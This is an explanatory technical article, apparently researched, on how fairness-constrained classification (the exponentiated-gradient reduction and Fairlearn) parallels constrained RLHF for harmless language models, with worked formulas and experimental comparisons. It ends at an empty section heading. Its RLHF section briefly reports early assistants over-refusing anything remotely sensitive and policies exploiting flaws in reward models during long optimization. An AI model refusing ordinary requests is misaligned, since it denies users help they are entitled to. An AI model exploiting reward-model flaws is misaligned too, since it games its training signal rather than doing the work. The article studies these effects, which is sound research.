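# What fairness-constrained learning teaches about harmlessness constraints in language model fine-tuning

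## Fair classification and harmless fine-tuning as constrained learning

Constrained learning trains a model to do well on one objective while keeping another measured quantity within a set limit. From the mid-2010s, researchers on fair classification used it to train models that make accurate decisions about credit, jobs or criminal justice while treating demographic groups alike by some numerical standard. From 2023, researchers on language models used it to train assistants to be as helpful as possible while keeping harmful output below a threshold. Both groups use Lagrange multipliers to solve nearly the same optimization problem. The fairness research is several years older and includes a good deal about how the method goes wrong.

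### Fairness as a limit on group differences

A binary classifier sorts cases into two classes. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) uses the standard example of a lender who wants to predict who will repay. Each training example consists of features X (income, payment history, size of the loan), a protected attribute A such as race or sex, and a label Y, here 1 for a person who repaid and 0 for one who defaulted. The classifier h maps X to 1 (lend) or 0 (refuse).

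Deleting race from the features does not settle the matter, because other features, such as a zip code, often reveal it. Researchers therefore put their conditions on the decisions themselves. The simplest condition is demographic parity, under which every group has the same approval rate:

$$P[h(X)=1 \mid A=a] = P[h(X)=1] \quad \text{for every group } a.$$

This is similar to the "four-fifths rule" in US employment guidelines, but stricter. Under that rule, each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate.

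*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) describes two flaws in demographic parity. A lender can satisfy parity by choosing applicants carefully in one group and at random in another, as long as the approval rates match. Parity also rules out perfect prediction whenever groups repay at different rates. Suppose 80 of 100 applicants in one group would repay and 50 of 100 in another. A perfect classifier approves 80% and 50%, which breaks parity. To restore it, the lender must refuse people who would have repaid or lend to people who will default.

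Hardt and colleagues proposed equalized odds instead. The condition compares groups only among people with the same true outcome:

$$P[h(X)=1 \mid A=a, Y=y] = P[h(X)=1 \mid Y=y] \quad \text{for every } a \text{ and } y \in \{0,1\}.$$

For y = 1, this equalizes the true positive rate, the share of good borrowers who get a loan. For y = 0, it equalizes the false positive rate, the share of eventual defaulters who get one. The perfect classifier in the example now passes, with rates of 100% and 0% in both groups, and the lender who picks at random in one group fails. A weaker version, equal opportunity, requires only equal true positive rates.

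In practice researchers rarely demand exact equality, which no finite sample could confirm anyway. They allow a small gap c, so that demographic parity becomes

$$\big|P[h(X)=1 \mid A=a] - P[h(X)=1]\big| \le c.$$

### RLHF and the pull between helpful and harmless

A language model, seen as a policy, is a probability distribution π(y | x) over responses y to each prompt x. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) changes that distribution to suit human preferences. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three steps. Developers begin with a model that can already follow instructions. They then collect human comparisons between pairs of responses to the same prompt, and train a second network, the reward model, to give the preferred response the higher score. The usual assumption, the Bradley-Terry model, ties scores r to choices:

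$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

A one-point lead in score for the first response corresponds to a 73% chance that a person prefers it, and a two-point lead corresponds to an 88% chance. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these probabilities, because they depend only on the difference between the two scores.

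In the third step the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts probability toward the responses that scored well. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

The second term is the KL penalty, which grows as the policy's output distribution moves away from that of a reference model, usually the model from before this step. A larger β keeps the two closer. The penalty is there because the reward model copies human judgment imperfectly, and long optimization exploits the imperfections. Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) showed this in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimized a policy against only one. The two reward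 models' scores agreed up to about 150,000 training samples, after which the one used for training gave higher scores than the other. According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations still used a KL penalty in 2026, though RLHF had become one of several training stages, alongside instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

Human preferences for helpfulness and harmlessness can conflict. Bai and colleagues collected two sets of comparisons. In one, crowdworkers asked the model for help and picked the better response. In the other, they tried to provoke harmful output, such as a plan for a bank robbery, and picked the more harmful response. Reward models trained mainly on one set did much worse than chance on the other. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) illustrates why with a user who asks how to become a serial killer. An annotator who judges only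 helpfulness should prefer a complete, well-organized answer, while one who judges only harm should prefer a refusal that warns of the legal risks.

Training on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness preferences can balance the two badly. Early on, many of the policies Anthropic trained gave the same exaggerated answers to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure at all. Bai and colleagues thought this happened because harmlessness is easier to learn than helpfulness, since a flat "I can't answer that" is probably enough to score very well on a harmful prompt. They partly fixed the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts, which amounts to adjusting a weight by hand.

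According to Lambert, excessive refusal has since become less prominent as the industry settled on a narrower set of harms. The conflict inside reward models remains, though. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained 54 reward models on helpful comparisons, harmless comparisons or both. On average, the models trained on both got right only 57% of what at least one model trained on a single type got right on helpfulness tasks, and 62% on harmlessness tasks. These were small models from the GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families. Bai and colleagues, whose largest model had 52 billion parameters, found that bigger reward models handled both kinds of data better, so it is unclear how large the effect is in today's largest systems.

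### One problem in two settings

Both fields can write what they want in the same form:

$$\min_{\text{model}}\; \mathbb{E}[\text{loss}] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[\text{violation}] \le \text{limit}.$$

For the lender, the loss is 1 for each wrong decision and 0 for each right one, so the expected loss is the error rate. Approval rates are expectations too, since the average of a series of ones and zeros is the share of ones. For the language model, the loss is the negative of the RLHF objective, and the violation is the output of a cost model, a network that scores how harmful a response is. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) gives the resulting problem, constrained RLHF, in one line:

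$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[c(x,y)] \le \tau.$$

| | Fair classification | Constrained RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Classifier h | Policy π |
| Objective | Low error rate | High reward, less the KL penalty |
| Violation | Gap between group rates | Cost-model score |
| Average over | People, within groups | Prompts and sampled responses |
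| Limit | Allowed gap c | Allowed average cost τ |

Fairness and harmlessness constraints have the same form, but they differ in how much accuracy or helpfulness they sacrifice. Equalized odds always permits the perfect classifier, and Hardt and colleagues saw it as an advantage that more accurate predictors can satisfy their definition more easily. Harmlessness looks more like demographic parity, which can rule out the perfect classifier. On the serial-killer prompt, the response with the highest helpfulness score is the harmful one, and a more capable model would only write a better version of it.

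### The Lagrangian as a game between two players

Ordinary training algorithms minimize a single number and have no place for a separate limit. The Lagrangian supplies the single number. It adds to the loss each constraint's violation times a weight, the Lagrange multiplier λ:

$$L(\theta, \lambda) = \text{loss}(\theta) + \sum_i \lambda_i \big(g_i(\theta) - c_i\big), \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0.$$

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, g_i(θ) for a measured quantity and c_i for its limit. Researchers usually treat the expression as a zero-sum game. A model player picks θ to make L small, and a multiplier player picks λ to make L large. (The "players" are two update rules in one program.) If the model breaks a limit, the multiplier player can push L as high as it likes by raising that multiplier. If the model respects every limit, no choice of multipliers can lift L above the loss. The model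 with the lowest worst-case L is therefore the solution of the constrained problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\, \max_{\lambda \ge 0}\, L(\theta, \lambda).$$

Agarwal and colleagues describe L as the amount that the model player pays the multiplier player. The algorithm searches for a saddle point, a model and a set of multipliers at which neither player can gain by changing its choice alone.

The search proceeds in turns. With the multipliers fixed, the model player finds its best response, the model that is optimal for those multipliers, or at least takes a step toward it. The program then measures the violation and adjusts each multiplier, most simply by

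$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(g(\theta) - c)\big),$$

where η is a step size. If the limit is 0.05, the measured gap is 0.12 and η is 10, the multiplier rises by 0.7. If the next model has a gap of 0.03, the multiplier falls by 0.2.

When the multipliers are fixed, the model player has a familiar problem to solve. In fair classification, this is cost-sensitive classification, in which each possible prediction for each training example has its own penalty. The exponentiated-gradient algorithm of Agarwal and colleagues passes a series of these problems to a standard learner. Computer scientists call this a reduction because it solves a new learning problem by repeatedly calling an algorithm for a familiar one. In constrained RLHF, the model player's problem is ordinary RLHF with r − λc as the reward. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment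 via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes practical constrained RLHF as typically following the same alternation, with approximate policy optimization followed by a gradient step on the multipliers.

When the loss and the constraints are convex (bowl-shaped, with no false minima), a saddle point exists under general conditions and solves the original problem. Neural networks make the problem non-convex. *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints* (Cotter, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) points out that a saddle point may not exist in that case, and the two players may cycle forever.

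A one-variable example that Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) adapt from earlier work in *Position* shows how a fixed multiplier can miss the constrained solution. The problem is to minimize cos x for x between 0 and π/2, subject to sin x ≤ ½. The solution is x = π/6, where cos x is about 0.87. But for any fixed multiplier λ, cos x + λ sin x is lowest at an end of the interval, never at π/6. If λ is below 1, the minimum is at π/2, where sin x is 1 and violates the constraint. If λ is above 1, the minimum is at 0, which more than satisfies the constraint but has a higher loss than necessary.

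If a fair coin toss chooses between the two ends, sin x and cos x both average ½. The first average meets the limit, and the second is well below 0.87. The difference of about 0.37 is the duality gap, the distance between the best value of the constrained problem and the best value reachable through multipliers. This lower average is the appeal of a randomized classifier, a probability distribution over classifiers from which the system draws one for each prediction. Ramirez and colleagues still found a single answer, recovering the correct x at every limit they tested, but only after damping the multiplier updates to stop the oscillation.

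### Why practitioners set a limit and not a fixed penalty

A developer could skip the game, choose one weight in advance and add the weighted violation to the loss. Cotter and colleagues, then mostly at Google, advised against this. They argued that a constraint means the same thing whatever other constraints the model has to meet. For example, a requirement that a classifier find 80% of the positive cases in India is the same whether it is the only requirement or one of a hundred. The effect of a penalty weight, however, depends on the other penalties. If the developer adds a second penalty, the old weight may yield 70% in India, or 90%, so both weights have to be tuned again. Weights are especially prone to interact in unexpected ways when the goals are measured on different data sets.

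Ramirez and colleagues compare how much tuning penalized and constrained methods need. In one case, finding the penalty that would leave a network about half sparse took seven full training runs, where a constrained method needs one. In another, a classifier's average predicted probability for one class had to reach 70%. They tried 20 values spread over six orders of magnitude, first as penalty weights and then as step sizes for the multiplier. None of the weights hit the target, while 15 of the step sizes did. At the target, the constrained model was 84% accurate, against 74% for the closest penalized one. The grid was coarse, and they concede that a finer one might well include a weight that works. Their argument is that a usable step size is much easier to find. They also argue that constraints help accountability, because loosening a stated limit is a visible change, whereas lowering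 a penalty weight can pass for routine tuning.

For language models, Dai and colleagues compared their constrained method with seven fixed weights on the cost score, from 0.01 to 100. High and low weights improved one goal at the expense of the other, and even the moderate weights, 1 and 2, did worse than the constrained method. The comparison used one 7-billion-parameter model and GPT-4 as the judge, so it adds only a little support to the fairness researchers' experience.

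Ramirez and colleagues favor constraints but accept that a penalty may be better for soft preferences and for proxy quantities with no clear threshold. This matters for harmlessness because a cost-model score is harder to interpret than a rate such as recall. Anyone with labeled data can check by counting whether a classifier reaches 80% recall, but a cost-model score gets its meaning from how developers trained the network. Comparisons fix only the differences between scores, so the zero point is arbitrary until something anchors it, as safety labels do in Safe RLHF. Cotter and colleagues' argument therefore only partly carries over. A limit on average cost keeps its meaning when developers add further limits, but it applies to a network's score rather than the number of harmful responses.

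Fairness researchers know of three ways a constraint can fail after training appears to satisfy it. A model that meets a limit on the training data can violate it on new data, and the bounds Agarwal and colleagues prove are loosest for groups with few examples. The guarantees for non-convex models apply to a random mixture of models, so any single model from the mixture may violate the limit. When training uses a measurable or differentiable stand-in for the real goal, a model can meet the limit on the stand-in while violating the limit on the goal.

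## The exponentiated-gradient reduction for fair classification

Methods for fair classification before 2018 tended to be restrictive. Some worked only for particular families of classifiers, such as support vector machines, and enforced a weaker condition than the developer wanted, such as zero correlation between decisions and the protected attribute. Others treated the learning algorithm as a black box and altered the data before training or the decisions afterwards. The post-processing method of Hardt and colleagues can adjust the decisions of any trained model, but it needs each person's protected attribute at decision time and may not produce the most accurate classifier that meets the fairness limit. Agarwal and colleagues also treated the learning algorithm as a black box, but their exponentiated-gradient reduction needs the protected attribute only during training, and they proved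 that its result is close to the best possible.

### Constraints as averages over fixed sets of people

The method accepts any fairness definition that fits the form

$$M\mu(h) \le c.$$

Here μ(h) is a list of averages, the matrix M adds and subtracts them, and c holds the limits. Each average is a conditional moment:

$$\mu_j(h) = \mathbb{E}\big[g_j(X, A, Y, h(X)) \mid \mathcal{E}_j\big].$$

The event E_j picks out a set of people, and the function g_j gives each of them a number between 0 and 1. For demographic parity, g_j is simply the decision h(X). With two groups, a and b, there are three averages: the approval rate in group a, the approval rate in group b, and the overall rate. Each group's rate has to match the overall rate from above and from below, so M has four rows, one for each of these inequalities:

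$$\mu_a - \mu_{\text{all}} \le c, \qquad \mu_{\text{all}} - \mu_a \le c, \qquad \mu_b - \mu_{\text{all}} \le c, \qquad \mu_{\text{all}} - \mu_b \le c.$$

Agarwal and colleagues released their code as Fairlearn, now an open-source Python library. Its user guide, *Reductions*, gives an example with ten people, five in each group. The classifier approves 60% of group a and 20% of group b, so the overall rate is 40% and the left-hand sides of the four constraints are 0.2, −0.2, −0.2 and 0.2. Because each constraint compares a group with the overall rate rather than with the other group, a limit of 0.01 allows the two groups to differ by up to 0.02.

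Equalized odds has the same form, but its events specify the true outcome as well as the group, so two groups need eight rows. Equal opportunity and equal overall accuracy also fit this form. A developer can impose several definitions at once, but the guarantees become empty if the definitions contradict each other.

The event E_j may depend on a person's features, group and true outcome, but not on the classifier. This rules out calibration and predictive parity. Predictive parity requires that the applicants the lender approves repay at the same rate in every group, and the set of approved applicants depends on the classifier.

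Suppose one classifier approves 10 people in a group, of whom 9 repay (90%), and another approves 90, of whom 45 repay (50%). A lender who chooses between them by coin toss approves 50 people on average, of whom 27 repay. The repayment rate among approved applicants is then 54%, not the 70% halfway between the two. The approval rate of a mixture, however, is the average of the separate approval rates, because the denominator is everyone in the group whichever classifier the lender uses. For the same reason, each person contributes a fixed amount to the approval rate. The algorithm relies on both properties.

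### One round of the algorithm

Agarwal and colleagues look for a randomized classifier Q. Its error and constraint values are weighted averages over the classifiers it mixes, so the Lagrangian is linear in Q:

$$L(Q, \lambda) = \widehat{\mathrm{err}}(Q) + \lambda^{\top}\big(M\hat{\mu}(Q) - \hat{c}\big), \qquad \lambda_k \ge 0, \quad \sum_k \lambda_k \le B.$$

The hats mark quantities measured on the training sample, and B caps the sum of the multipliers. A function that is linear in both arguments always has a saddle point over sets like these, so the duality gap is zero. This holds even when the classifiers are decision trees or neural networks, because the problem is linear in the mixing probabilities, not in the classifiers' parameters.

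Each round begins with the multipliers. The program keeps a running score θ_k for every constraint, starting from zero, and converts the scores into multipliers:

$$\lambda_k = B\,\frac{e^{\theta_k}}{1 + \sum_{k'} e^{\theta_{k'}}}.$$

In the simple update from the previous section, a violation adds to the multiplier, but here it adds to the exponent. The multiplier therefore grows by a percentage, and a constraint that stays violated soon takes most of the budget. The 1 in the denominator acts as a dummy constraint that no classifier can violate, and it absorbs the budget when the real constraints hold.

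Next, the program turns the multipliers into prices. For demographic parity, the costs of refusing and approving person i are

$$C_i^0 = \mathbf{1}\{Y_i \ne 0\}, \qquad C_i^1 = \mathbf{1}\{Y_i \ne 1\} + \frac{\lambda_{A_i}}{p_{A_i}} - \sum_{a} \lambda_a.$$

The indicator **1**{·} is 1 when the condition in braces is true and 0 otherwise, so it adds a penalty of 1 for a mistake. The share of group a in the data is p_a, and λ_a is the multiplier for "group a's rate is too high" minus the multiplier for "group a's rate is too low". Approving one more member of a group raises that group's rate by more when the group is small, so the formula divides by the group's share p_a. Approval also raises the overall rate, with which every group is compared, and the last term accounts for this. In the first round all scores are zero, so the opposing multipliers cancel and the penalties are those of ordinary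 classification. The first classifier is therefore the one the lender would have trained without any constraint.

Suppose that group a makes up 0.6 of the data and group b 0.4, and that the net multipliers are 0.12 for group a and 0 for group b. In a real run, group b's multiplier would usually be negative here, but zero simplifies the arithmetic. The cost of approving someone changes by 0.12/0.6 − 0.12 = +0.08 in group a and by 0/0.4 − 0.12 = −0.12 in group b. The average change over the whole population is 0.6 × 0.08 − 0.4 × 0.12 = 0.

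Most learning algorithms don't accept a separate loss for each decision on an example, but many accept a label and a weight. With two classes, the conversion is exact. The label is the decision with the lower loss, and the weight is the difference between the two losses.

| Applicant | Cost of refusing | Cost of approving | Label | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group a, repaid | 1 | 0.08 | Approve | 0.92 |
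| Group a, defaulted | 0 | 1.08 | Refuse | 1.08 |
| Group b, repaid | 1 | −0.12 | Approve | 1.12 |
| Group b, defaulted | 0 | 0.88 | Refuse | 0.88 |

All the labels are still the true ones. The learner now gives slightly more weight to defaulters in group a and good borrowers in group b, so it tends to approve fewer people in group a and more in group b. Larger multipliers change the labels too. With a net multiplier of 2 for group a, the adjustments are about +1.33 for group a and −2 for group b. A good borrower in group a is then labeled "refuse" with a weight of 0.33, and a defaulter in group b is labeled "approve" with a weight of 1.

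The program passes these weighted examples to the learner, which returns a classifier that is the best response to the current multipliers. The learner does not receive the fairness definition and does not need group membership as a feature.

The program then adds the new classifier to the collection. After t rounds, the current solution is the mixture that uses each of the t classifiers with probability 1/t, together with the average of the t sets of multipliers. To decide whether to stop, the program computes how much each player could still gain against the other's average. The multiplier player's best move is to put the whole budget B on the most violated constraint, or to set every multiplier to zero if the mixture violates none. Finding the model player's best move takes another call to the learner with the average multipliers. If neither gain exceeds a chosen accuracy ν, the program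 returns the mixture.

Otherwise it updates the scores and starts another round:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\big(M\hat{\mu}(h_t) - \hat{c}\big).$$

Say the new classifier approves 55% of group a and 40% of group b, or 49% overall. Group a's rate is 0.06 above the overall rate and group b's is 0.09 below it. With a limit of 0.01 and a step size η of 2, the score for "a too high" rises by 0.10 and the score for "b too low" by 0.16. Before rescaling, the multipliers for these two constraints grow by about 11% and 17%. The scores for "a too low" and "b too high" fall by 0.14 and 0.20.

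The method returns the average because the individual rounds may not converge. The exponential update has no regret, meaning that over many rounds the multiplier player does almost as well as it would have with the best fixed multipliers in hindsight. The model player responds optimally in every round. Together, these properties make the averages approach a saddle point, but they don't guarantee anything about the last classifier. The lender has to use the whole mixture, so two identical applicants can get different decisions, which is the usual objection to the method.

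### How many rounds, and how close

The proof bounds the regret and divides it by the number of rounds. After t rounds, the most that either player could still gain satisfies

$$\nu_t \le \frac{B \log(|\mathcal{K}|+1)}{\eta t} + \eta \rho^2 B,$$

where |K| is the number of constraints and ρ is the largest amount by which any classifier can violate one of them. A small step size shrinks the second term but slows the decline of the first. If the developer sets η to ν/(2ρ²B), the algorithm reaches accuracy ν within

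$$\frac{4\rho^2 B^2 \log(|\mathcal{K}|+1)}{\nu^2}$$

rounds. The number of constraints hardly matters, since it enters only through a logarithm. Going from 2 groups to 20 multiplies the bound by about 2.3. Accuracy is expensive, though: halving ν quadruples the number of rounds.

For demographic parity, ρ is at most 2. With two groups, B = 10 and ν = 0.05, the bound on the number of rounds is 16 × 100 × log 5 / 0.0025, or about 1.03 million, and each round requires retraining a classifier.

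The randomized classifier that comes out, Q̂, then satisfies the following with high probability on new data from the same source:

$$\mathrm{err}(\hat{Q}) \le \mathrm{err}(Q^{*}) + 2\nu + \tilde{O}(n^{-\alpha}),$$

$$\gamma_k(\hat{Q}) \le c_k + \frac{1+2\nu}{B} + \sum_j |M_{k,j}|\, \tilde{O}(n_j^{-\alpha}).$$

Q* is the most accurate randomized classifier that truly meets the limits, and γ_k is the left-hand side of constraint k. Õ omits constants and logarithmic factors. The exponent α is ½ for most families of classifiers, so the last term in each line shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of a sample size.

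The term (1 + 2ν)/B appears because the multipliers are capped. Suppose the mixture breaks a constraint by an amount v. The multiplier player can put its full weight B on that constraint, which adds a penalty of B × v. The model player could avoid the penalty by switching to a mixture that meets every limit, which would raise its error by at most 1. Near a saddle point, B × v therefore cannot be much more than 1. With B = 10 and ν = 0.05, the term equals 0.11, so even after a million rounds the guarantee allows a group's approval rate to miss its limit by 11 percentage points, before any sampling error. Reducing this to one point would require B = 110, which would raise the bound on the number of rounds to about 125 million.

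The sampling error in the first line depends on n, the size of the whole data set, because everyone in the data contributes to the error rate. The sampling error in the second line depends on n_j, the number of people in each event, because the approval rate of group a is an average over that group's members alone. Take 10,000 applicants of whom 100 belong to a minority, with approval rates near 50%. The standard error is 0.5 percentage points for the overall approval rate and 5 points for the minority's. Another 10,000 applicants from the majority would reduce the first standard error but not the second. Equalized odds makes this worse by splitting each group by outcome. If only 20 of the 100 defaulted, the minority's false positive rate is an average over 20 people, with a standard error of about 11 points. The real bounds are wider still, because they have to hold for every classifier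 the learner might have picked after seeing the data.

Agarwal and colleagues allow for this by loosening each limit during training from c_k to ĉ_k = c_k + ε_k, where ε_k is larger for smaller groups. Without this slack, chance variation in a small group could rule out the truly best classifier. Based on their theory, they also recommend letting B grow and ν shrink as the data set grows, so that optimization error falls along with sampling error. With α = ½, the number of rounds then grows with the square of the number of examples, so ten times as much data could require a hundred times as many rounds.

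### What people run in practice

By default, Fairlearn stops after 50 rounds and sets its tolerance parameter, eps, to 0.01. In an older copy of Fairlearn's *exponentiated_gradient.py*, the budget B is 1/eps, or 100. With two groups and accuracy 0.05, the theory would allow about 100 million rounds for that budget.

The code narrows the difference in several ways. Its initial step size is 2/B, or 0.02, about 320 times the step that the theorem prescribes for these settings, and the code reduces it if progress stalls. From the second round on, the code also solves a linear program to find the best mixture of all the classifiers trained so far. The classifiers no longer need equal probabilities, which would keep an unhelpful early classifier in the mixture for a long time. The code keeps either the equal-probability solution or the linear program's solution, whichever has the smaller remaining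 gap. By default, it sets the target accuracy according to the statistical uncertainty in the error rate, so it doesn't optimize more precisely than the data can support.

A run that reaches round 50 without converging still gives a usable guarantee. According to Fairlearn, the error exceeds the best possible by at most twice the remaining gap, and the violation is at most 2 × (eps + gap). If eps is 0.01 and the gap is 0.05, the violation is at most 0.12. The million-round figure is a poor guide to running time because a developer can measure the gap instead of assuming the worst case. But both bounds describe the training data, and they assume that the learner returns the best classifier for each set of weights. Logistic regression and boosted trees only approximate this, because they minimize a smooth substitute for the number of mistakes.

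### The 2018 experiments and the grid search

Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on four data sets:

- Adult: 48,842 people from a census, with the task of predicting income above $50,000 and gender as the protected attribute. A second version combined gender with race to make four groups.
- COMPAS: 7,918 criminal defendants, collected by the news organization ProPublica, with the task of predicting reoffending and race as the protected attribute.
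- Law school: 20,649 students, with the task of predicting who eventually passes the bar exam and race as the protected attribute.
- Dutch census: 60,420 people, with the task of predicting who has a prestigious occupation and gender as the protected attribute.

Agarwal and colleagues trained on a random 75% of each data set and tested on the rest, using logistic regression and gradient-boosted decision trees as the learners. With each learner, they ran the algorithm at many tolerances between 0.001 and 0.1. They used the same tolerance for every group, although in theory smaller groups should have looser limits. They compared the results with an unconstrained classifier, the post-processing method of Hardt and colleagues, and two methods that change the training data. Reweighting gives examples different weights so that group and label become statistically independent. Relabeling changes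 the labels of examples near the decision boundary.

On test data, the reduction matched or beat every alternative, up to statistical uncertainty. Another method often beat relabeling on both accuracy and fairness. Reweighting gave efficient trade-offs but often left a large disparity. Post-processing reduced disparity to levels statistically indistinguishable from zero, but sometimes had a higher error than the reduction at a similar disparity. Almost all the methods could remove much of the disparity with little loss of accuracy, except on the Dutch census data, where the relative increase in error was largest.

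Agarwal and colleagues did not test the reduction without the protected attribute at decision time, though being able to work without it is one of the method's main advantages. Post-processing needs the attribute, so they gave it to every method as a feature to make the comparison fair. Their results therefore don't show how much accuracy the reduction loses when the lender doesn't know the applicant's group.

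They also tested a simpler version without the game. When there are few constraints, a developer can try a grid of multiplier values, train one classifier for each, and keep the one with the preferred trade-off. With two groups and demographic parity, the developer searches over a single number, because the cost adjustments for the two groups must cancel on average. In the worked example, choosing +0.08 for group a fixes −0.12 for group b. Every classifier on the grid is deterministic, which avoids the objection to random decisions.

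The grid search is weaker in principle because it can only find classifiers that are best responses to some fixed set of multipliers. The cosine example in the previous section shows how such a search can skip the point the developer wants. On the training data, the grid search sometimes failed to reach the lowest disparities, but on the test data its performance very closely matched that of the full algorithm. This suggests that, for problems of this size, the precision gained by mixing classifiers was small compared with sampling error.

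The number of classifiers in a grid search rises quickly with the number of groups. Three groups need a two-dimensional grid. The four-group version of Adult needs three dimensions for demographic parity and six for equalized odds. At 20 values per dimension, that is 8,000 classifiers for demographic parity and 64 million for equalized odds. The exponentiated-gradient version avoids this rapid growth because its bound depends only on the logarithm of the number of constraints.

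### More classes and more than one definition

The original method handles only two classes, and Fairlearn's reductions still have no multi-class version. *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (Boubekraoui, d'Aloisio and Di Marco, 2026) extends the method to any number of classes and to several fairness definitions at once. Its version of demographic parity requires every group to have the same chance of receiving each possible prediction. With two groups and five classes, this takes 20 constraints, and the matching version of equalized odds takes 100. The paper also defines a constraint that imposes both.

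The multi-class version keeps the same game and the same general guarantee, with a gap that shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T rounds, but it calls the learner differently. Each training example now has one score per class, and the program keeps only the class with the highest positive score as the label and the largest absolute score as the weight. This loses nothing with two classes, because there is only one wrong answer, but with five it treats all four wrong answers as equally bad even when some are worse than others. The convergence theorem allows for an imperfect learner by adding an error term τ to the bound, but it does not limit how large τ can be, so the evidence that the multi-class version works is mostly experimental.

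Boubekraoui and colleagues ran ten-fold cross-validation on seven multi-class data sets, using logistic regression. In 90.5% of their comparisons, at least one version of the method beat the unconstrained model on the trade-off between fairness and the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Predictive quality dropped noticeably mainly on the Crime and Obesity data sets, which have the most classes. The tests on one of the seven data sets provide little evidence about discrimination, because it concerns wine quality and the protected attribute is the type of wine.

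For two-class problems, they ran the original algorithm on three data sets, once with demographic parity and once with equalized odds. Each version did best on the measure it was constrained to meet. On Adult, the version with demographic parity made the classifier less fair by the other two measures, which compare error rates. The combined constraint reduced all three measures on every data set, though usually by less than each specialized version reduced its own measure.

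*Measuring Fairness in Financial Transaction Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports a similar outcome in an applied case. It applied the reduction with demographic parity to a classifier built with XGBoost, which uses boosted decision trees, and compared demographic groups with a reference group of 40-year-old white men. Disparities shrank overall and precision improved, but more groups failed the test for equal true positive rates.

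The algorithm worked correctly in both cases, because it enforces only the constraint it is given. The choice of fairness definition therefore matters more than tuning the optimizer. Suppose that a lender with perfect foresight equalizes approval rates for the two groups from the previous section, in which 80 of 100 and 50 of 100 applicants would repay, by approving 65 in each. In the first group, 65 of the 80 applicants who would repay get a loan, or 81%. In the second, all 50 do, along with 15 people who will default. The approval rates are now equal, but the true positive rates, which were equal before, differ by 19 points.

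It is less clear how much tuning the method needs. The Alan Turing Institute's *Exponentiated Gradient Reduction* warns that convergence can be slow and sensitive to the learning rate and the tolerance. Boubekraoui and colleagues varied both settings and found stable results on most data sets, though results again varied most on Crime and Obesity. The choice of learner had a clearer effect. Their method gave the best trade-offs with XGBoost, but with random forests a method that rebalances the training data did better. They suggest that XGBoost can follow gradual changes in the weights, whereas a random forest turns them into noise. Training a logistic regression took about 10 seconds with a single fairness definition, up from 2 seconds without constraints, and predictions were no slower on average.

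### Is the reduction still the best choice?

The 2018 comparison with post-processing has held up less well than the theory. In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) evaluated thousands of models on several tabular data sets. Post-processing the most accurate model they could find, however unfair it was, gave trade-offs between accuracy and fairness at least as good as those of every other method they could feasibly evaluate. They attribute earlier findings to the contrary to two common errors: comparing methods built on different underlying models, and comparing methods that enforced the constraint to different degrees. Hardt had also co-written the original post-processing paper.

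The second error is relevant to the 2018 experiments, which tested the reduction at many tolerances but post-processing only at full strength. Agarwal and colleagues counted the choice of tolerance as an advantage of their method. If post-processing can be relaxed in the same way, as Cruz and Hardt's results imply, that advantage disappears. The remaining practical advantage is that the reduction can be used without knowing an applicant's group at decision time.

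Angelozzi and Arcolezi (2026), in *Where to Intervene?*, also found post-processing stronger for classifiers trained on synthetic records, which were generated with random noise to protect the privacy of the people in the original data. Across four data sets and 20 random seeds, the exponentiated-gradient reduction kept accuracy close to that of the unconstrained model but reduced disparities only moderately. Two post-processing methods generally offered better trade-offs. The comparison was not quite even, because in the main experiments post-processing also had a set of real records for calibration, while the reduction had only synthetic ones.

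The reduction remains a standard baseline. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues, 2026) compares it with a network pretrained on many synthetic tables. Given a new table with one column marked as the protected attribute, the network predicts in a single pass, without further training. On income data from Alabama, the network matched or beat the reduction on equalized odds and equal opportunity when the protected attribute was gender, but the reduction had better trade-offs on both measures when the attribute was age.

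On 12 other tasks, Kenfack and colleagues measured AUC, which is how often a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The reduction lowered XGBoost's AUC from 0.803 to about 0.70, while the mildest version of the pretrained network that they tested there stayed at 0.803 and was also fairer. Part of the drop may occur because XGBoost gives each person a finely graded score, whereas the reduction mixes yes-or-no decisions from a limited number of classifiers, so many people end up tied. A lender who uses the score to set interest rates would notice the difference, though one who only approves or refuses loans might not. The reduction also has to repeat its whole series of training runs for each new task or protected attribute.

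## Randomized classifiers and attempts to make them deterministic

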